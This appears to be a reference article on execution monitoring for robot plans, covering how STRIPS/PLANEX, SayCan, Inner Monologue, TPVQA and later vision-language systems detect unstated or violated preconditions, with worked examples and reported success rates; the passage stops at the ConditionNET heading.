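# Checking a robot's plan as it runs: how success detectors and vision-language models catch preconditions that a language model left out

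## Preconditions a plan leaves out, and how a robot can check for them

In robotics, execution monitoring means checking a plan against the world while the robot carries it out. Every plan rests on assumptions about the scene, and some of them turn out to be false once the robot starts to move. Monitoring became more important around 2022, when research groups began using large language models to write robot plans. These models can turn a spoken request into a sensible list of steps, but the list seldom mentions what each step depends on.

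A robot asked to "heat the soup in the microwave" might follow a plan of three steps: pick up the bowl, put the bowl in the microwave, and switch the microwave on. Each step is a skill, a short behaviour that the robot can already perform and that the planner can call by name. The planner is the component that chooses the sequence of skills. Here it is a language model, while in older systems it was a logic program. A skill's effect is the change it should cause, so the effect of the second step is that the bowl is inside the microwave. A precondition is a condition that must hold for the skill to have that effect. A monitor is any component that checks during the run whether a condition holds or a step worked.

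The three-step plan mentions none of its preconditions. The table lists five, which are unstated preconditions if the robot's written skill descriptions don't mention them either. The shut door would also require adding a step to the plan.

| Unstated precondition | Step that needs it | When a violation shows |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open | Put the bowl in | To a camera, before the run starts; otherwise when the bowl hits the door |
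| The microwave is empty | Put the bowl in | Once the door is open; otherwise when the bowl meets the plate already inside |
| The door is shut again | Switch on | Before the button press, to a camera; otherwise when the microwave fails to start |
| No metal spoon is in the bowl | Switch on | At once if the handle sticks out; if the soup covers it, when it sparks, or never |
| The power is on | Switch on | Before the run, if the display is dark and the monitor checks it; otherwise perhaps only when someone tastes the soup |

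A missing power supply is hard to detect by sight. After pressing the button, the robot sees a closed door with a bowl behind it, just as it would if the microwave had worked. Removing the spoon stretches the definition of a precondition a little, since the soup may well heat up with the spoon still in it. It counts if the intended effect is hot soup and an undamaged microwave, which is surely what the person asking wanted.

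### The qualification problem

In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1977) explained why no one can write down all of an action's preconditions, a difficulty he called the qualification problem. Suppose a program contains the rule that people who get into a boat and propel it to the far shore will arrive there. The rule is false if the boat leaks or has no oars, and once those exceptions are added, a critic can always supply another. McCarthy's example was a diesel boat whose exhaust stack is hit by a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk.

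McCarthy returned to the boat example in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. He wrote that the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other, and that however long the list of requirements grows, anyone can still think of one that is not on it. A long list is also impractical, because a robot that had to confirm every item before setting off would hardly ever leave.

His way out was to replace the open-ended list with one general condition, that the action works unless something prevents it. For moving a block x onto a block y in a situation s, the rule reads:

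∀x, y, s: [∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s)] → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s))

Separate axioms then name the known obstacles, for instance that another block sits on top of x. What remains is to justify the belief that no other obstacle exists, and for this McCarthy proposed a rule of conjecture, circumscription. If A(P) is the collection of known facts about a predicate P, the rule is the schema

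A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)).

In words, if a narrower predicate Φ would fit the same facts, then P covers nothing beyond Φ. Applied to "prevents", the schema implies that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the given facts. If those facts include no leak or missing oars, the boat counts as usable. If we then add the fact that it leaks, that conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary deduction, by contrast, adding a fact never invalidates a theorem.

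Circumscription lets a robot act on an incomplete list of preconditions by assuming the list is complete, but that assumption may be false. McCarthy wrote that the conclusion is correct only if the facts included everything relevant, and that a person on a real river bank would treat it as a hypothesis. He added that a program might carry out its plan at once or might first look for further facts that would change it. Execution monitoring is a form of the second, more cautious option, in which the robot keeps looking for such facts throughout the run.

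### STRIPS, PLANEX and the blocked door

By then, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute had built a robot that worked from written preconditions. Shakey was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, touch sensors and a push bar, and it moved boxes around a suite of seven rooms. Its planning program, STRIPS, represented each action with a precondition written as a logical formula, a delete list of statements that stop being true, and an add list of statements that become true (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*). A set of formulas called the model recorded what the system treated as true about the rooms.

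STRIPS worked backwards from the goal. To get a box from the next room into room R1, it searched for an action whose add list would put a box in R1, and found "push the box through the door". That action required the robot to be in the same room as the box, so this precondition became the next goal. The action "go through the door" would achieve it, and the robot could do that from where it stood, so the search ended with a plan of two actions.

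People wrote those preconditions, and the surviving versions differ. In their introductory example of going through a door, Fikes and colleagues require only that the robot be in one room and that the door connect that room to the other. The version for their experiments also requires the robot to be next to the door and the door to be open. In *Research and Applications*, the laboratory's report on its work of 1970–71, Raphael, Duda and colleagues instead require the doorway to be unblocked on both sides, and don't mention whether the door is open. The introductory version is no doubt simplified for readers, but the two working versions, written for the same robot in the same building, each omit a condition that the other contains.

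A second program, PLANEX, supervised the run. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, set out how it decided what to check. Let a plan have n actions. Write Pᵢ for the statements that STRIPS used to prove the precondition of action i, Aᵢ for the statements that action i adds, and Kₙ₊₁ for the statements that prove the goal. Then, going backwards through the plan,

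Kᵢ = Pᵢ ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ \ Aᵢ).

So Kᵢ, which Fikes called a kernel, contains whatever action i needs, plus whatever the rest of the plan needs that action i will not provide. If Kᵢ holds, and the actions have the effects in their descriptions, the plan from action i onwards will reach the goal. Before every action, PLANEX searched backwards from the goal kernel for one that held. If the goal kernel held, it stopped. Otherwise it executed action i for the first Kᵢ it found to hold, then searched again. This loop skipped steps whose effects were already in place and repeated steps that had failed. When no kernel held, PLANEX called STRIPS for a new plan.

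In the soup example, PLANEX could check only the preconditions that someone had written down. If an engineer had written "the door is open" as a precondition of putting the bowl in, the formula would carry that condition back into K₁, because picking up the bowl does not open the door. Before the robot touched the bowl, PLANEX would detect that the door was closed. (Given an accurate model, STRIPS would have planned a step to open the door in the first place.) If nobody had written "the microwave is empty", that condition would appear in no kernel, and PLANEX would never test it.

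PLANEX checked even those against the model rather than the rooms, so its checks depended on how new facts got into the model. Fikes described an anticipated run, not an actual one, in which the model wrongly lists a door as open, puts one box in the wrong place and omits another. As the robot heads for the misplaced box, it bumps into the omitted one. The movement routine backs the robot away, takes a picture and adds the obstacle to the model, and PLANEX orders the same movement again. The robot then finds no box where the model put one, takes another picture and corrects the box's position in the model. The box is already next to its intended neighbour, so PLANEX skips the push that would have brought them together. When the robot finds the door shut, no kernel holds any longer, and STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors.

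Fikes and colleagues report a similar real run. Shakey was supposed to go from one room through a second into a third. In the second room, it found a box in front of the door it needed. PLANEX stored the plan in a general form, with variables in place of particular rooms and doors, and it found another set of values that satisfied the conditions. The robot then went around through a fourth room. A single run is little evidence of reliability, but this one shows that feedback can repair a plan when an assumption about the scene fails.

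Raphael and colleagues described a version of this experiment while it was still being planned, and they were more candid about its assumptions. The robot was to photograph its path because its model marked that room's contents as unknown; the model allowed for new objects only in that room. Once the vision routine found the box, it would also record it as pushable, "perhaps optimistically", in their words. This engineering shortcut assumes, as in McCarthy's phrase, that the box can be pushed "unless something prevents it".

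Making a completely new plan after every step was too slow. In the 1972 experiments, STRIPS took about three to fourteen minutes to produce plans of four to seven actions from scratch.

Later researchers tried to check for more than the written preconditions. Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2008) used general knowledge about the domain to derive expectations that weren't written into any particular action, and compared them with what the robot observed. One version of their system assumed that sensors were reliable and actions had certain outcomes; the other used probabilities to handle uncertainty about both. They tested both versions in simulation and on real robots. In the soup example, the general knowledge might be that a running microwave hums and lights up. A monitor could then check for sound and light after the button press, even though the description of "switch on" mentions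 neither. *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics*, by Konečný, Stock and colleagues, likewise proposed a separate model for execution, because planners work with very abstract descriptions while causal and temporal knowledge about how actions unfold is often available elsewhere. Both approaches let a monitor check more, but someone still has to write down the additional knowledge.

### What changes when the plan is ordinary language

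When STRIPS makes a plan, it proves that each action's listed preconditions will hold when the action's turn comes, and it keeps the statements it used so that PLANEX can recheck them. A plan in ordinary language only names the actions. "Put the bowl in the microwave" doesn't say that the door must be open or that an earlier step should open it. A language model may well answer correctly if asked whether a microwave door must be open, but it can write the plan without answering that question, and a robot that receives only the plan has no list of preconditions to check.

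The model may also lack facts about the scene. A planner that works from text alone cannot tell whether the microwave is empty or has a plate in it. So more preconditions go unstated than in STRIPS, where an engineer set out to list them and missed some.

SayCan, an early language-model planner that Google researchers published in 2022, gave each available skill two scores. A language model scored how useful the skill would be as the next step, and a learned value function scored its chance of success given the current camera image. The robot performed the skill with the highest product of the two scores. The value function thus served as a rough check before each step, without explicit preconditions. After the step, however, the system added the skill to the text of the plan as though it had worked, and the language model used that text to choose the next skill. If the robot had tried to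 pick up a bowl and dropped it, the plan would still list the bowl as picked up.

### Three moments to check, and two ways to be wrong

A monitor can check before a step, during it or after it. A check before the step can detect a closed microwave door while the soup is still safe on the counter, but only if the monitor has been set up to check the door. A check after the step tests whether the intended effect came about, which can usually be worked out from the name of the skill. Here, it tests whether the bowl is in the microwave. This check can reveal a problem even when nobody listed the missing precondition, because a closed door, a full microwave and a cause that no engineer imagined all leave the bowl outside. However, it detects the problem late, perhaps after the soup has spilled, and doesn't identify which condition failed. A check during the step can stop the arm when the bowl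 touches the door, provided the monitor runs fast enough and can recognize signs of failure.

The monitor can be wrong at any of these moments. If it reports that a step is done when it is not (a false success), the robot continues as if the step were done and, for example, presses the start button of an empty microwave. If it reports that a finished step is not done (a false failure), the robot repeats the step, and may take the bowl out of the microwave and put it in again. Papers often call these errors "false positive" and "false negative" respectively, but the labels swap when a paper treats failure as the thing to detect.

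The end of a movement is weak evidence of success. Shakey's designers, Raphael and colleagues, warned their programmers that a forward roll could end because the robot had hit something rather than because it had arrived.

A single accuracy figure can hide either error. If 80 per cent of steps succeed, a monitor that always reports "done" is right 80 per cent of the time but never catches a failure. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, is 0.50, the same as chance. False failures also become more likely over a long plan. If a monitor wrongly reports failure on 10 per cent of successful steps, and its errors are independent, a run of ten successful steps has a 65 per cent chance of at least one false failure (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

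### Five requirements

Feedback at run time can make up for an unstated precondition only if five conditions hold. The list is this reference's own analysis, not a result from the literature.

1. The violation leaves a trace that the robot's sensors can pick up. A closed door does; a spoon under the surface of the soup may not.
2. The monitor looks for that trace, at a time when it is there. A dark display gives the power cut away, but not to a monitor that asks only whether the bowl is inside.
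3. The monitor judges the trace correctly. Glare on the glass can make a closed door look open.
4. The planner finds the cause. "The bowl is not in the microwave" fits a closed door, a full microwave and a clumsy grip, and trying again helps only with the grip.
5. A repair is still possible with the skills the robot has. A robot that cannot pull a handle gains nothing from a correct diagnosis of the door, and no skill puts spilt soup back in the bowl.

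Luck can occasionally replace the fourth requirement, as when a person opens the door between two attempts. Otherwise the robot needs all five, so moderate weaknesses add up. If each requirement held nine times in ten, given the ones before it, the robot would recover from about 59 per cent of violations. Shakey's blocked door met all five. The box was in plain view, the robot detected it, the entry in the model was right, and there was another way round. The fourth requirement took almost no extra work, because testing written preconditions one by one also shows which of them failed. If a monitor tests only the effect of a step, the planner has to work out the cause by other means.

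## Inner Monologue: telling the planner whether each step worked

SayCan added every skill to its plan as though it had worked. A few months later, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), a group that included many of the same Google researchers, dropped that assumption in *Inner Monologue*. Without retraining the language model, they added a line of text about each step's outcome to its prompt before it chose the next step.

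### What SayCan could already catch

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) tested SayCan on 101 instructions, using PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, as the planner. In a mock office kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 per cent of the instructions, and the robot completed 74 per cent. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. Presumably most of that 21-point gap comes from runs in which the plan was right but a skill failed.

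The value function, SayCan's rough check before each step, partly made up for preconditions that nobody had written down. In an empty part of the room, for instance, it gave every "pick up" skill a low score. When Ahn and colleagues removed the value function, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84 to 67 per cent. The largest drop, from 64 to 18 per cent, was on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the scene, such as putting a coke on the counter when part of that job was already done.

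But the value function only predicts whether a skill will succeed and doesn't track whether the last one worked. Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that the planner may not get the feedback it needs when a skill fails or the scene changes, and they pointed to Inner Monologue as the remedy.

### The loop

Inner Monologue runs in a cycle:

1. The language model reads the prompt, which contains the person's instruction and everything recorded so far, and names a skill.
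2. The robot runs that skill's low-level policy, the controller that turns camera images and a short instruction into movements.
3. A program or a person describes the result in words, and the system appends the description to the prompt.
4. The language model reads the longer prompt and names another skill, or ends the task.

The difference from SayCan fits in one line of notation. Let i be the instruction, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ₋₁ the skills run so far, and f₁ to fₙ₋₁ the feedback after each. SayCan's language model scored a candidate skill ℓ by

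p(ℓ | i, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ₋₁),

whereas Inner Monologue's conditions on the feedback as well:

p(ℓ | i, ℓ₁, f₁, …, ℓₙ₋₁, fₙ₋₁).

In the kitchen experiments, the system still combined the language model's score with the value function's, as SayCan did.

Inner Monologue used several kinds of feedback, which differ in what they can reveal about an unstated precondition. For example, a robot may try to put a bowl of soup into a microwave whose door is shut.

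Success detection reports whether the last skill succeeded. After the bowl hits the microwave door, the system adds a failure message to the planner's prompt. The message indicates that the bowl is not in the microwave, but it doesn't mention the door.

The planner receives passive scene description in a fixed format after every step, whether or not it is useful. One form lists the objects that a recognition system has found. Another records task progress, or which parts of the goal the robot has achieved so far. Either could help here only if its format included the state of the door. An object list such as "bowl, microwave, counter" can be accurate without showing whether the door is open.

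In active scene description, the language model generates a question, and a person or a vision-language model answers it in free text. The answer to "Is the microwave door open?" would show whether the robot needs to open the door first. But the planner has to generate that question, and a planner that left the door out of its plan may well leave it out of its questions.

### Blocks on a simulated table

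In the first experiments, a simulated robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. The planner was a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by later standards. Huang and colleagues ran 50 episodes of each task and added random noise to the camera images, to the output of the pick-and-place policy and to the positions where the arm set things down. Scripts with access to the simulator supplied all the feedback, so the experiments tested how the planner used good feedback but not whether a robot could obtain it.

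| Task | Object list | Object list and success detection | Object list and task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up one block and place it | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Put all the blocks in one bowl | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| Put the blocks in bowls of matching colour | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Stack all the blocks | 4% | 10% | 26% |

Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so a difference of 14 points could easily be chance, and the fall from 52 to 46 per cent is too small to interpret. The gains of 26 points on matching and 22 on stacking from task progress are too large to dismiss as chance.

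A report on the last step may not be enough when a robot is stacking blocks, because adding a third block can knock over the two beneath it. The success detector checks only the block the robot has just moved, while a record of task progress also shows that the earlier blocks are no longer in place. PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey, handled this case through its kernels, which carried forward every listed condition that the rest of the plan still needed. A success detector has no such list and checks the effect of each step only once, so it can miss a later change that undoes an effect the remaining steps depend on.

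### A real table

On a real table, the feedback came from a trained model that recognized objects in camera images and simple rules that used its output to judge whether a step had worked. The robot did ten runs each of two tasks: finishing a stack of three blocks, and sorting fruit and bottles onto different plates. The researchers again added noise to the arm's movements, because otherwise it stacked blocks so well that the planner had few failures to recover from. The paper's main text puts this noise at 4 millimetres, but the appendix gives 1.5 and 0.7 centimetres, so it's hard to say how severe the test was.

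A version given a list of objects at the start and no feedback afterwards succeeded in 4 of 20 runs (20 per cent). Adding success detection alone raised this to 9 (45 per cent), and adding both success detection and a fresh object list after each step raised it to 18 (90 per cent). The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 4 and 18.

Some objects were hidden behind or beneath others when a run began. A planner with only the initial list of objects could not plan for a piece of fruit missing from it, and a success detector would not reveal the fruit, because no step had involved it. New observations added the missing objects to the list. This is the closest the tabletop experiments came to an unstated precondition, because the plan depended on the list being complete.

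The failures that the researchers caused on purpose can happen even when the plan is correct. If noise makes the gripper miss a block by a centimetre, the remedy is to run the same skill again, and the planner doesn't need information about why the step failed.

### The office kitchen

The third set of experiments used SayCan's mobile robot, skills and planner in an office kitchen, with SayCan itself as the baseline. The tasks were moving objects, moving objects while also driving between places, and opening or closing drawers. In some runs a person deliberately made a skill fail.

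| | SayCan | With success detection | With success detection and object recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Undisturbed** | | | |
| Moving objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Moving objects and driving | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| **Disturbed by a person** | | | |
| Moving objects | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Moving objects and driving | 0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
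| **All runs** | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Inner Monologue reports 120 evaluations. The percentages fit about 40 runs per system, so 120 is probably the total for all three, and some entries in the table seem to rest on as few as four runs. With so few runs, the overall rise from 30.8 to 48.7 per cent is suggestive at best. The disturbed runs are better evidence that feedback helps. SayCan almost never recovered in them, as one would expect of a planner that has no way of learning that a step failed, while the versions with feedback sometimes did.

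In the kitchen, a learned image classifier reported whether each step had succeeded, but a person identified the objects. The last column therefore estimates what the system could do with near-perfect object recognition. The 48.7 per cent is closer to the performance of an autonomous robot than the 60.4 per cent in that column. In a separate case study, the robot could also ask questions of a person who could see the kitchen and understood the task.

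The table also shows that even with feedback, the best version failed more often than it succeeded in the disturbed runs, both those with objects and those with drawers. A planner that gets feedback still depends on skills that work, and SayCan's drawer skills were weak. In 21 earlier trials, Ahn and colleagues had found that the plan was correct every time but the execution succeeded in only a third.

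These figures are from 2022. Language models and image classifiers have improved greatly since then, so LADDER, a study that used 2026 models, is a better guide to how much checking each step raises task success today. The division of labour in the loop, in which one component reports an outcome and another has to decide what to do about it, has aged less.

### The block that was too heavy

A demonstration on Huang and colleagues' project page came closer to showing a violated precondition than anything in the three experiments. The instruction was to put any two blocks into a purple bowl. The robot tried to pick up a purple block, which the researchers had deliberately made too heavy for it, and failed. The planner then received the hint "the purple block is too heavy" and proposed finding a lighter block, and the robot completed the task.

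"The block is light enough to lift" is a good example of an unstated precondition, because nobody would think to put it in a plan and a camera can't see it. The success detector correctly reported a failure, since the block stayed on the table. But a yes-or-no detector could have given the same report if the gripper had slipped, if the arm had aimed slightly to one side, or if someone had glued the block down. The best response to a slip is to try again, while the best response to a heavy block is to choose another one.

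The planner changed its plan after receiving a hint that contained the diagnosis. Huang and colleagues don't say who or what supplied the hint. The success detector could not have supplied it, and an object list would still have included a purple block. The demonstration shows that a language model can revise a plan once it is given the cause of a problem, but it doesn't test whether this planner could have found the cause on its own.

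It also helped that the instruction allowed any two blocks. If the person had asked for the purple one, the planner couldn't have completed the task even with a correct diagnosis. The planner's text also didn't include the weights of the other blocks, so "find a lighter block" was a reasonable guess that happened to work. The researchers chose this and several other examples, such as switching goals when a person changes the instruction halfway through, to illustrate abilities they hadn't prompted for. They report no success rate for the block example.

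*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) measured how much it helps to tell the planner why a step failed. The system had a written list of preconditions for each skill, so when a step failed it could look up which one was not met. One version gave the planner only the words "Task Failed", while another also named the unmet precondition. In VirtualHome, a simulator of household chores, the planner got past 191 of 744 precondition errors (26 per cent) with only "Task Failed", and 214 of 506 (42 per cent) when given the cause.

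A plan can get past an error and still not finish the chore properly. Human judges rated 41.1 per cent of the VirtualHome plans correct without the cause of the error and 42.6 per cent with it, which is no real difference. On a four-legged Spot robot with one arm, the share rated correct rose from 18.3 to 31.7 per cent, and the share the robot could execute from beginning to end rose from 75 to 100 per cent. That test covered only six tasks in two scenes each. Naming the cause seems to help, but how much varies a good deal with the setting.

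In a footnote, Raman and colleagues compare their "Task Failed" message to Inner Monologue's success detection, and add that because Inner Monologue's skills failed at random, it used this detection to decide whether to repeat an action. This is a fair reading of the experiments, since noise and human interference mostly produced failures that another attempt could fix. The published gains are therefore better evidence for retrying than for repairing a plan with a missing precondition. Later systems tried to supply the cause of a failure automatically. REFLECT, for example, explains a failure from a record of the robot's whole run.

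### When the report is wrong

In Huang and colleagues' analysis, feedback reduced planning errors and the overall failure rate but introduced new kinds of failure. They traced the remaining failures to the success detector, the planner and the low-level control.

When the success detector wrongly reports a failure, the robot repeats a step needlessly. A false report of success does more damage because it hides the true state of the scene, so nothing prompts the planner to return to the failed step. SayCan has the same problem because its planner gets no feedback on whether a step worked.

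Retrying makes false successes more important than they first appear. Suppose that a skill works with probability p on each attempt, that the detector misreports a successful attempt as a failure with probability a, and that it misreports a failed attempt as a success with probability b. If the robot keeps trying until the detector reports success, the chance that the step has really worked is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b].

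For a skill that works 60 per cent of the time, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the formula gives 87 per cent, so even a mediocre detector helps a great deal. But if a precondition is violated, p is zero and so is the result. The robot will keep pushing the bowl against the shut door until the detector wrongly reports success, which has a 67 per cent chance of happening within five attempts when b = 0.2. The formula assumes that the detector's errors are independent. A real detector that looks at nearly the same picture each time will probably give the same answer, so the robot will either move on wrongly after the first attempt or stay at the door until it reaches a retry limit.

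### When the planner ignores the report

Huang and colleagues report that in some runs the planner failed by ignoring correct feedback and proposing skills for objects that weren't in the scene. They don't say how often this happened.

Later work found the same problem in other systems. *EmbodiedEval* (2025), a benchmark for models that act in simulated environments, lists imagined objects among its main categories of error, along with agents that repeatedly pick up the same object and fail to adapt after an unsuccessful attempt. *HEAL* (2025) examined planners whose instructions mention something the scene doesn't contain. Such a planner may send the robot to look for it, which can lead to navigation errors or unsafe behaviour. Outside robotics, *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that language models often fail to take in external corrections. It ruled out the models' confidence, their familiarity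 with the material and the difficulty of the reasoning as explanations, but did not fully explain the cause.

Inner Monologue leaves the name of a failed skill in the prompt and adds a note that it failed, which may make the planner more likely to choose that skill again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested such records on six small language models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) that were calling software tools and repairing programs. After a failed call and its error message went into the prompt, every model became more likely to write the same call again. In a choice among four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

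To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. The presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83 per cent of the effect. An explicit instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition even more common, because it restored the prompt that had produced the mistake. Keeping the diagnosis but leaving out the wording of the call worked best, removing 76 per cent of the effect.

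Gumaan's experiments did not involve robots, and PaLM was hundreds of times larger than any model tested. But Inner Monologue's tabletop planner, at 1.3 billion parameters, falls within the range of sizes that Gumaan tested. If the effect carries over, some of the planner's seemingly sensible retries may have been copying. The noise experiments could not have revealed this, since repeating the step was usually correct. When a precondition is violated, the same tendency would keep the robot retrying at the shut door.

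How much the planner reasons about feedback also matters. In *ReAct* (2022), a language model writes free-form thoughts between its actions. It succeeded in 71 per cent of tasks in a text-based household game, against 53 per cent for a version restricted to the kind of feedback Inner Monologue uses, which covers what the agent observes and what remains to be done. The restricted version often couldn't work out where an object was likely to be. The ReAct team built this imitation of Inner Monologue itself, so the size of the gap deserves some caution.

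Larger and newer models do better, though not uniformly. *From Language to Action* (2026) reports that language-model agents often changed their plans without help after trying to put an object in an occupied space or pick something up with a full hand. Both actions violate a precondition. Models of around 24 billion parameters were less capable, and some fell into endless loops. These findings come from watching the runs, and the paper gives no counts. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds a written record to the robot's own control model. After a failed grasp, the model records that the object is not secured, reopens the gripper and tries again. A version without the memory could remain stuck until time ran out.

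*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of recent models. Its agents write a robot's control program, receive a report on how it performed in simulation, and revise the program before the next round. Because they make repairs between runs, they have more time to reason than they would during a run. Four of the models began with success rates of 43 to 45 per cent. After two rounds of the same kind of feedback, Claude Opus 5 had reached 74 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 64 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 48 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 46 per cent. The success of a model's first plan is evidently a poor predictor of how well the model will repair it.

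Chen and colleagues also varied the feedback while keeping the agent the same. The agent succeeded 25 per cent of the time with a report on each whole run, and 52 per cent with a report on each skill. Reports on the whole run worked much better for packing syringes, with 90 per cent success against 50. Reports on each skill helped most when the task was to hang up a wrench, where they raised success from 7 to 90 per cent. With only the overall result, the agent kept rewriting the final reach, because that was where the robot visibly missed. The robot had actually gone wrong several steps earlier, when it misjudged the position of the wrench's ring. The more detailed report exposed this mistake by recording the values that each skill returned and what had changed in the scene, which is much more information than whether the skill had worked.

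## TPVQA and ConditionNET: asking whether an action's known preconditions hold

A robot with a written list of an action's preconditions can check the list before it moves. If an item is false, the robot has identified the cause of a failure before it happens. Shakey's supervisor, PLANEX, worked this way in the early 1970s, but it compared the list with a stored model of the rooms rather than with the rooms themselves. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a question and answer in text, made it possible to compare the list with camera images.

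### From a precondition to a question

*Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduces TPVQA, a system that checks whether an action's known preconditions hold. Its plans come from a classical planner, not a language model, so someone has already listed each action's preconditions and effects in a STRIPS-style domain description. For example, place_on(A, B), which puts object A on object B, requires in_hand(A) and near(B).

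TPVQA adds checks around every action:

1. It reads the action's preconditions from the domain description.
2. It turns each precondition into a question, using a hand-written template. For in_hand(A), the question is "Is object A in a robot's hand?"
3. A VLM called ViLBERT answers each question from the robot's current camera image.
4. If the preconditions don't hold, TPVQA corrects the planner's record of the world, and the planner makes a new plan from the corrected record.
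5. If they do hold, the robot acts, and TPVQA then asks about the effects. If the effects are missing, the robot checks the preconditions again and repeats the action.

The system checks the preconditions a second time because a failed action can make them false. An apple that misses the table may land on the floor, and the robot must then pick it up before trying to place it again.

Suppose a robot drops a plate on the way to the sink and is about to run wash(plate). The planner records each action's effects as though the action had worked, so its record still contains in_hand(plate). The VLM answers that there is no plate in the hand, and TPVQA deletes the entry. The new plan starts with goto(table) because the original problem description puts a plate on the table. That entry may also be out of date, and if the plate is on the floor, the robot won't detect that it is missing from the table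 until it gets there.

The check is weaker than the list of preconditions in two ways. The template for near(B) is "Is there an object B in the image?", so a table at the far end of the room would count as near. ViLBERT also often gave contradictory answers, such as that an apple was both on the table and in the hand, so TPVQA makes a new plan only if most of an action's preconditions appear to be false. Place_on has two preconditions and a dropped object violates only one of them, so the majority rule, taken literally, would let the robot go ahead with an empty hand.

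### How well the questions worked

Zhang and colleagues tested TPVQA in a simulation without physics, on three tasks of four to seven steps: washing a plate, serving breakfast and cutting an apple. For each action, the researchers had ten images of success and ten of failure. Some were photographs, but most were made by an image generator. Each action had a 25 per cent chance of failing, and when it failed, the system saw one of the failure images.

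| Question put to the VLM | Washing a plate | Serving breakfast | Cutting an apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the listed preconditions hold? | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Is the action possible? | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Do the listed effects hold? | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Was the action successful? | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The figures are the share of correct answers. Asking "Is the plate clean?" worked better than asking whether washing the plate had succeeded. TPVQA also completed more tasks than any of the four systems Zhang and colleagues compared it with, but an accuracy of 0.53 is barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

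One of the four comparison systems was a planner that used no images. With a 25 per cent chance of failure at each step, it should complete all four steps of washing a plate in about 32 per cent of runs (0.75⁴). It still completed more tasks than the two systems whose questions gave only the action's name, so a monitor that is wrong often enough is worse than having none.

### Better vision models and more questions

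The same group later replaced ViLBERT with GPT-4. *DKPROMPT* (Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues, 2024) tested each version of the system on five household tasks in a simulator, running most tasks about 20 times per version.

| What the system checked | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.1% |
| Listed preconditions only | 41.5% |
| Listed effects only | 53.0% |
| Listed preconditions and effects | 66.5% |
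| Whether each action was possible and had succeeded, by name | 54.0% |

Checking only preconditions can miss a failure of the last action, because no later action depends on it. In the egg-cutting task, the final cut failed half the time by design. The version that checked only preconditions succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, about what one would expect if it missed those failures, while the full version succeeded in 15 of 20. The simulation also favoured checks on effects, because only the robot's own actions could go wrong. If a person had moved things between steps, there would have been more problems for precondition checks to detect.

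DKPROMPT beat a VLM that planned the tasks by itself by 66.5 to 2.2 per cent. In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) point out that the comparison was uneven because the VLM planner got no feedback during the run. When they gave both approaches feedback, the result depended on the setting. Averaged over five open models, checking listed conditions solved 46 per cent of tasks in a world of coloured blocks, against 9 per cent for VLMs that chose the actions directly, but in a simulated household checking conditions solved 5 per cent and choosing actions directly solved 34 per cent. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, though it is no longer among the strongest models.

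The household failures came mostly from wrong answers about preconditions. Even the strongest models were less than 90 per cent accurate on whether something was open, reachable or next to something else, and a task could require up to 120 answers. Even if each answer had a 99 per cent chance of being right and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 120 right would be 30 per cent. A wrong "no" put a false entry into the planner's record, which sometimes left the planner with no possible plan, while a wrong "yes" made the robot attempt the same impossible action repeatedly.

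Newer systems add steps meant to make the answers more reliable. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind TPVQA, describes a system that asks a VLM about the same precondition in several wordings. If the answers disagree, or if the VLM reports that the view is insufficient, the robot moves its camera and asks again. In a 100-trial test on a real robot, the system completed 88 per cent of tasks, against 76 and 69 per cent for two earlier systems. *PLanAR* (2026) also checks the whole goal at the end of the plan, which can reveal that a later step has undone an earlier effect.

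Another approach is to keep the VLM's uncertainty. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, give the example of a VLM that sees a radio behind an empty gripper and reports that the robot is holding a book. Their system stores a probability β for each condition instead of a yes or no. When a new image gives the probability p, the update is

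logit(β) ← logit(β) + logit(p), where logit(x) = log[x / (1 − x)].

The planner then looks for a plan that succeeds in enough of the likely states to reach a chosen probability of success. If the estimate starts at 0.5, two images that each give 0.8 raise it to 0.94. That is too high if both images show the same radio from the same angle, because the formula treats them as independent evidence.

### ConditionNET: learning the conditions from examples

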